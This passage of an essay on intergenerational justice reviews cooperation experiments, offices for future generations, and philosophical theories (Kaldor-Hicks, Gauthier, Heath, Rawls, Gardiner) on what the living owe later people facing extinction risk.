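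Voting reliably protected the pool only when it bound every player. In a third version of the game, only three of the five players had to follow the vote, and the other two took what they liked. In simulations of longer games based on players' actual choices, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 per cent under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial version with the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries.

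Other rules have helped less. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of the same generation punish one another in a similar game. Groups then provided for their successors roughly twice as often, but the last group still rarely benefited.

Players may empty the pool because they do not care about the next group, or because they expect the others in their own group to empty it anyway. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, tried to separate these reasons by testing visitors to science events in Montpellier. When one person decided for a whole generation, 97.8 per cent of those in the first generation left enough for the next. When three people decided separately, 69.9 per cent took no more than their share. At these rates, the pool would last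 an average of 4.7 generations out of five with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three.

Bayle and colleagues conclude that conflict within a generation is the main obstacle to cooperation with the future. In their game, a world state would solve most of the problem without any payment from later people. But the study did not ask players what they expected others to do, so it could not test this explanation directly. The players were also visitors to a science event, who may care more about the environment than most people do.

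These games involve very little money. Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans online and paid them 50 cents plus at most $1, so holding back cost a player about 50 cents. The average payment in the Montpellier study was €2.58. Hauser and colleagues note that people are about as generous in other online games as in laboratory games with stakes ten times as high. That suggests players would also give up $5, but it is weak evidence about whether voters would give up 5 per cent of their income.

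The benefits in the game are also unusually certain. A group that takes 50 units knows that the pool will refill, while a government that spends billions on safety may reduce the risk only slightly, or not at all. Hauser and colleagues' players also left as much for the next group as they took. In Shulman and Thornley's example, people pay much less relative to their incomes, but the benefit is a tenth of a percentage point increase in the chance of survival.

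The games also provide little evidence about how people value bringing others into existence. Someone who arrives to find an empty pool is disappointed, but she exists and still gets her 50 cents, so concern for her is like concern for a stranger alive today. Players might treat people quite differently if those people's existence depended on what others did. The games are harder than the real problem in one respect, because players gain nothing by holding back, while most measures against extinction also protect the people who pay for them.

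### Offices for future generations

The voters in these experiments considered only one question, which was about their successors, while a real parliament also has to deal with hospitals, roads and the next election. Several governments have therefore appointed someone to represent future generations.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and makes recommendations. Public bodies must publish a response to the recommendations, and they must follow them unless they have a good reason not to or choose a different course of action. The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone.

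The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh First Minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much her opposition mattered. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use the Act to challenge a school closure, because she considered the Act's duties deliberately vague.

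Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills. He was entitled to enough time to prepare his comments, which let him delay legislation. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later abolished the office.

Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, ask authorities to stop damaging the environment and take part in court cases. In 2012, a new law made the post a deputy's position under a general ombudsman, with fewer independent powers. The deputy still had some influence, and spoke out against a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The Constitutional Court struck that law down in 2018. But the deputy could not have overturned it alone,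 and the court could do so because the constitution protects natural resources for future generations.

International bodies have mostly made commitments without creating strong offices. In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and promised to take later people's interests into account. They agreed to review their progress in 2028 and noted the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy. The declaration is not legally binding and provides no money. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that fairness between generations should guide how courts interpret states' duties on climate change. That opinion does not bind states either, although national courts can draw on it.

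The European Union made one of its commissioners, Glenn Micallef, responsible for intergenerational fairness in December 2024. His post does not let him veto laws on behalf of future generations. In 2025 the European Commission brought together a panel of randomly chosen citizens to help it prepare a strategy on intergenerational fairness.

*Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), published by the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, describes a stronger form of representation proposed by Jörg Tremmel, the journal's chief editor. A separate "future branch" of government would represent future citizens when parliaments make laws. A constitution might protect such a branch better than ordinary laws protected the Israeli and Hungarian offices, but living people would still choose its members and could amend the constitution.

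### Representation without payment

In the opening example, the living lose $60 billion by paying for safety that is worth $900 billion to later people. If a commissioner persuades parliament to count that $900 billion, the programme passes a cost-benefit test, but the living still bear the loss. Payment from later people would turn that loss into a gain, while a commissioner can only ask the living to accept it. As Leigh puts it, unborn people are "unrepresented stakeholders" whose interests affect policy only through the values of people now alive. The commissioner's office can remind voters of those values, but voters who do not share its concern can ignore it or close it.

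A veto would do more. If a future branch could block new roads until parliament had paid for asteroid defence, the living would have to bargain with it. Like a ruling in favour of Coase's neighbour with the smoky chimneys, this would change who has to pay whom. Later people would still pay nothing, and the living would pay for safety in return for permission to do other things.

Most of these offices also represent the future people of one country or region and spend their time on matters such as planning and pollution. Even if the Welsh government followed all of its commissioner's advice, this would have almost no effect on the global risk of extinction, and other countries could still free-ride on whatever Wales did. Representation at the UN could address that problem, but the declaration lets every government decide how much to do.

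Anyone who speaks for future people also has to guess what they want. A commissioner cannot consult the people of 2300, and they cannot correct or dismiss her if she gets it wrong, as a lawyer's client could. Bayle and colleagues mention a method called Future Design, which brings imaginary members of future generations into present negotiations. This may make participants more generous, but they can speak only from what they already know and value.

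People with good lives in 2300 will almost certainly be glad that humanity survived, but it is much harder to guess how much they would have given up for a slightly better chance of survival. One commissioner might support a safety programme even if the living funded it by leaving less capital to later people, while another might insist that later people should have both the safety and the capital. They could also disagree about a technology that would make later people much richer but might prevent them from existing. In an ordinary bargain, the buyer settles such questions by accepting or refusing a price, but a commissioner has only her own judgement and the preferences of people alive now to rely on.

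## What the missing bargain implies about duty

If a collector would pay $1 million for your grandmother's ring, you have a reason to sell it. If he can't get the money to you, that reason disappears, and you don't owe him the ring. But if a child is drowning in a pond, you have a reason to wade in even though she can't pay you. Future people might pay a great deal for their safety if they could. Philosophers who disagree about what the living owe them partly disagree about whether future people are more like the collector or the child.

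### Payment that nobody makes

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that makes actual payment unnecessary. A change counts as an improvement if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay. In Kaldor's example, repealing Britain's Corn Laws made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. He thought economists could recommend repeal because the country could have covered the landlords' losses. He considered whether it should do so a political question.

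The programme in the opening example passes this test. Later people gain $900 billion and the living lose $60 billion, so later people could cover the loss fifteen times over. If a change is justified whenever the winners could compensate the losers, it doesn't matter that later people have no way to pay.

The usual objection to hypothetical compensation is that the losers receive nothing. A landlord ruined by cheap grain is no better off because someone could have compensated him. Hicks hoped that losses would even out over time, because someone who loses from one reform will gain from others. But every programme that mainly protects later people costs the living something and brings them little in return. Living people did gain from their ancestors' efforts, but they will keep those gains whatever they decide now.

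The test also gives more weight to the rich, because willingness to pay rises with wealth. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in 2300 will be about 230 times as rich as people today. If they spend the same fraction of their income on safety, the value of a statistical life will rise from $7 million to about $1.6 billion, and one life in 2300 will count as much as 230 lives today. But economists usually discount future sums, and at 4 per cent a year, $1.6 billion in 2300 is worth only about $34,000 today. With discounting, one life today counts as much as 200 lives in 2300, but neither ratio depends on how much those people's lives matter.

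It is also unclear what later people "could" pay. No payment could make up for a programme that took 96 per cent of living people's income, so such a programme would fail the compensation test however much later people valued it. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass this test. The non-identity effect makes this outcome likely, since the people born under each policy would pay to keep the policy that led to their existence.

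At best, then, the test estimates how much future generations would gain. It doesn't explain why people alive today should give up anything to benefit them.

### Justice as mutual advantage

David Hume argued in 1751 that rules of justice are useful only in certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Goods must be scarce but not desperately so, people must be neither perfectly generous nor entirely selfish, and they must be able to affect one another. Hume imagined creatures living among us that were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that we should treat them kindly but that justice would not restrain us. The people of 2300 have even less power over us than those creatures would.

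The philosopher David Gauthier based a moral theory on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The people in his theory care only about themselves and accept moral rules because each of them gains by it. They bargain over the surplus that cooperation creates. Each first claims as much of it as she could get without driving the others away. They then settle on the split that minimizes the largest fraction of a claim that anyone gives up. Two farmers who could add 100 sacks to their combined harvest by sharing a plough would each claim 100 and settle for 50. Someone who adds nothing to the surplus has no bargaining power.

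Gauthier thought his theory could still protect later generations, because people of different ages are always alive together. Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, illustrates the idea with a family. Your future nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000. She knows this, so unless you save £10,000 for him, she will keep her money for her own old age instead of looking after you. If your care would otherwise cost more than that, saving for him is in your interest, even if you die before he is born.

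In 1997 the philosopher Joseph Heath tried to formalize this idea as a repeated game, which Arrhenius simplifies. Four people are alive at any time, one from each generation, and each lives for four periods of 20 years. If x people cooperate, each of them gets 2x and anyone who defects gets 2x + 3, so everyone gets 3 if nobody cooperates. People in their last period always defect, because nobody can punish them later. The others cooperate until someone defects before her last period, and after that nobody cooperates again. A person who follows this rule gets 6 in each of her first three periods and 9 in her last, for a total of 27. If she defects in her first period, she gets 7 then and 3 in each later period, for a total of 16.

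Suppose the four grow corn together and discover a fertiliser that gives them a larger harvest now but permanently ruins the soil after 80 years. Nobody can gain by cooperating once the soil is ruined, so cooperation unravels back to the present, just as pensions do when everybody knows which generation will be the last. Even a selfish generation would therefore reject the fertiliser. Heath concluded that each generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones, and that only investment policies fair to every later generation can last.

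Arrhenius doubts this backward reasoning, which leads to paradoxes elsewhere, but his main reply is that the threat would not cover other harmful fertilisers. The table compares the fertilisers.

| Effect of the fertiliser after 80 years | Does cooperation survive until then? | What later people get |
|---|---|---|
| Ruins the soil for ever | No, on Heath's argument | 3 each |
| Ruins the soil for 20 years | Yes | 3 each for 20 years, then the usual harvest |
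| Leaves cooperation only slightly better than working alone | Yes | Slightly more than 3 each, for ever |
| Makes working alone worthless and cooperation barely worthwhile | Yes | Barely enough to survive, for ever |

If the soil recovers after 20 years, the youngest person in the period before the damage gets 22 over her life by cooperating and at most 14 by defecting. She cooperates because she needs the later harvests, so the people who used the fertiliser lose nothing. In the last two rows, later people are much poorer but still do better by working together. In the last row, they would starve if they carried out their threat.

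Extinction looks like the first row, because it ends cooperation for good. But most dangerous policies only make extinction more likely. Suppose the fertiliser leaves the soil alone but might wipe out humanity after 80 years, and let s be the chance that people survive. In the period before the danger, the person with the weakest reason to cooperate has one period of life left after it. If she cooperates, she gets 6 now and 9 later, and if she defects, she gets 7 now and 3 later. She will cooperate if

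6 + 9s ≥ 7 + 3s

This is true whenever s is at least one in six, so people in this model go on cooperating even when the chance of extinction is as high as five in six. Everyone who chose the fertiliser enjoyed the larger harvest and died before the danger came. Heath's threat cannot stop a selfish generation from risking its successors' existence.

Heath accepts that his game allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. He proposes choosing among them by imagining a bargain in which all generations share the surplus roughly equally. Arrhenius objects that self-interest gives nobody a reason to follow this imaginary bargain, so the theory has brought in fairness from outside. Weikard describes a similar dilemma for contract theories: weak assumptions lead to results that conflict with basic moral beliefs, while stronger ones risk making the theory incoherent.

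Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, again defends indirect reciprocity, in which the person who benefits you need not be the person you benefit. His example is retirement. Workers in rich countries give up about 20 per cent of their earnings and expect to live comfortably for about 18 years after they stop working. Even retirees who saved privately and have no pension depend on younger people to produce everything they consume, and younger people could refuse by letting inflation destroy the value of those savings. The example shows, as Heath claims, that generations can cooperate without ever meeting, but workers could keep supporting the old while everyone ignored a danger two centuries away.

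Reciprocity might also run forwards. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes a debt in which A gives to B but B gives "back" to C. The living would repay their ancestors by looking after their own descendants. Karnein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, asks what B owes if A destroyed 20 per cent of the world. If B need only treat C as A treated B, B may destroy another 20 per cent, so any duty not to do so must come from some standard other than reciprocity. Karnein adds that such a debt connects each generation only to the next, while a danger created today may skip two generations and harm the third. The living also cannot look to most of their ancestors for an example of how much to spend on preventing extinction, because people had no means of causing it until the twentieth century.

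A recent paper, *Why we need future generations*, tries to avoid these problems by claiming that later people already benefit the living. It argues that people invest for the long term because they expect successors, so it is rational for them to guarantee those successors enough to live on. For instance, a company can borrow to build a tunnel because people not yet born will pay to use it. This gives the living a selfish reason to want later people to exist, but the reason weakens quickly for more distant generations, because income expected more than a century from now adds little to asset prices.

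Under mutual-advantage theories, therefore, people in the distant future have no claim of their own to protection. The living may protect them out of kindness, or because someone who can reward or punish the living happens to care about them. These theories offer even less support for a duty to make people exist, because someone who never lives contributes nothing to any surplus and has no reason to complain about how others divide it.

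### Duties to people who cannot pay

Impartial consequentialists think we should bring about the best outcome we can, counting everyone's welfare equally, whether or not later people can reward us. If they also hold the total view, they think this duty includes creating people, through ordinary births as well as by preventing extinction. On that view, people should have more children whenever those children would have good lives and gain more welfare than others would lose. A consequentialist with the usual person-affecting view would protect later people from harm but would see no gain in creating them.

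John Rawls also tried to stop the powerful from dictating terms. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in history. But they know that they are all alive at the same time. As Arrhenius and Andersson explain in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, this means they could agree to leave nothing to their successors and lose nothing by it, because earlier generations have already saved whatever they were going to save.

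Rawls first avoided this result by assuming that each person cares about somebody in the next generation. Jane English objected that he had elsewhere given good reasons not to assume benevolence, and Brian Barry called the assumption ad hoc. Arrhenius and Andersson think the assumption gives the wrong reason for protecting later people. Planting a bomb that will kill children in a park several generations from now is wrong for the same reason as killing children there today. On Rawls's account, the later children matter only because their deaths would distress someone who matters to someone else, and so on back to us.

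In his later work, Rawls defined the just savings principle as the one people would want all earlier generations to have followed. If they chose to save nothing, they would have inherited nothing, and if they demanded enormous savings, they would have to save as much themselves. What each generation has received from earlier ones gives it a reason to accept the principle, so it doesn't need payment from its successors.

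Arrhenius and Andersson report two objections by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner: the first generation inherits nothing, and the principle runs into trouble when earlier choices determine how many generations there will be. The second objection is serious when the principle is applied to extinction. The people choosing know that they exist, so they know humanity survived whatever risks their predecessors ran. They might even prefer their predecessors to have taken the risk and spent the money on roads instead of prevention. They would want protection from dangers still to come, but the principle gives them no reason to wish that past generations had guarded against an extinction that didn't happen.

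Giving every possible person a say would remove this bias, but Rawls thought it would "stretch fantasy too far". It might also commit those people to principles that would bring as many of them as possible into existence. The just savings principle covers how a generation should treat any successors it has, but it does not support a duty to ensure that it has them.

Gardiner starts from the imbalance of power that Hume thought put people outside justice. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), he describes a series of generations, each able to take goods that benefit it now but harm later people. Nearly every generation would do better if all of them held back, but each does better by taking the goods whatever the others do. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, he argues that this is worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because two prisoners can hurt each other but later people can do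 nothing to earlier ones. For Gardiner, this weakness is why the living need moral limits. He also warns that people in such a position will be tempted by any argument that suits them, and the argument that future people can't pay us suits the living very well.

A charge of exploitation requires a victim. A generation that leaves its successors in danger exploits them, and one that causes extinction wrongs the people it kills. But people who never exist are not victims, so Gardiner's argument does not by itself support a duty to create them.

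An argument from rights leads to a similar result. Karnein discusses a bomb under a kindergarten that will explode in six years and kill five-year-olds who are not yet alive. If a fertility doctor planted it, and the plot made her too nervous to tell her assistant which embryos to use, these children might owe their existence to the plot. She would still violate their rights, because every person has a right not to die in this way. FitzPatrick (2007), in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, also holds that the rights of future people bind us despite the non-identity effect, and that discounting cannot weaken them.

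With these rights, people killed by an asteroid in 2150 have a claim to protection that they lack on the strict person-affecting view. But only people who will actually live have these rights. If the asteroid killed 10 billion people, each of them would have a claim, but the people who would otherwise have been born in 2300 would not. So most of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate create no duty on this view. Of the views considered here, only consequentialism combined with the view that additional lives have value makes the absence of those lives a reason for greater sacrifice.

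### How much the living should give up

A duty to protect later people might require large sacrifices from the living. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, repeats William Nordhaus's complaint about the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that hardly discounted future welfare. On the Review's assumptions, we should cut consumption per person from $6,600 to $2,900 for one year to prevent a loss of $100 a year to people who consume $87,000 a year, starting two centuries from now and continuing forever. If there are enough future people, small gains to each of them can justify almost any sacrifice by the living, even when the living are much poorer.

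Rendall replaces this with a rule to minimise expected deprivation, which is the share of people at risk of falling below a satisfactory life, multiplied by the probability of their doing so and the severity of their deprivation. Under this rule, luxuries for the rich never outweigh the needs of the poor. He thinks the world can easily afford to spend 1 or 2 per cent of its income on preventing a climate disaster without making anyone poor. At today's output, that is $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion a year, or 30 to 60 times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. But the rule would not condemn the painless extinction through infertility that Parfit described, because nobody would be deprived.

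Even so, Rendall thinks it would be unfair to make the living bear the whole cost. He compares them to someone with a good job who expects to leave her children a fortune but would leave them penniless if she died in an accident just as the markets crashed. She should buy life insurance, and she may pay for it by saving less. Her children will probably inherit a smaller fortune, but they will still have more than she did. In the same way, the living may borrow or cut investment to protect descendants who will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in 50 years will be 2.7 times as rich as we are, or 2.6 times as rich if the debt takes 2 per cent of their income. The argument fails if later people turn out to be poorer than we are.

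Broome supports payment from later people for a different reason. He accepts that people who emit greenhouse gases unjustly harm others, and that the best climate policy would probably require a sacrifice from the living. But the living have refused to make one for decades, so he would first pursue a policy that requires no sacrifice from anyone, because holding out for the best policy might mean getting none. Haste matters even more with extinction, because nobody can make amends afterwards. If a programme would halve a risk of one in six per century, waiting ten years for a fairer arrangement would lower humanity's chance of survival by nearly one percentage point.

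The objection is that the living would then be paid to stop imposing a risk. If a factory owner poisons a village's water, the villagers may have to pay him to stop, but he has no right to their money. Gardiner has compared such arrangements between generations to extortion. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not account for this injustice because it uses the status quo as its baseline. If later people have a right not to face the danger, the living deserve no compensation for ceasing to impose it.

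This objection does not apply to payment for asteroid defence, since nobody alive put the asteroid on its course. But Ord estimates that human activity causes nearly all of this century's existential risk. Most living people have little control over that activity, so a taxpayer who helps pay for monitoring new pathogens is doing others a service and could fairly ask later people to share the cost. A laboratory that wants money to stop a reckless experiment, by contrast, is in the same position as the factory owner.

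Nobody can bargain with the living over the price either. The living would collect the payment themselves, by borrowing or leaving less capital, so they could take nearly the whole gain. If the payment grew with the danger, they could also profit by creating new dangers and charging to remove them. In the opening example, a $60 billion limit on the payment would prevent both abuses and still leave the living no worse off, but only the living could enforce that limit.

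This dispute matters little for a modest programme. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $40 billion a year, or about $5 for each person alive, and almost any theory that recognises a duty to later people would allow governments to demand that much without compensation. The dispute matters most for dangerous technologies that might make people richer and lengthen their lives. The living would ask the most for giving these up, and Jones's figures suggest that extra consumption might never be enough to persuade them. But their claim to payment is also weakest in these cases, because they would be creating the danger themselves.
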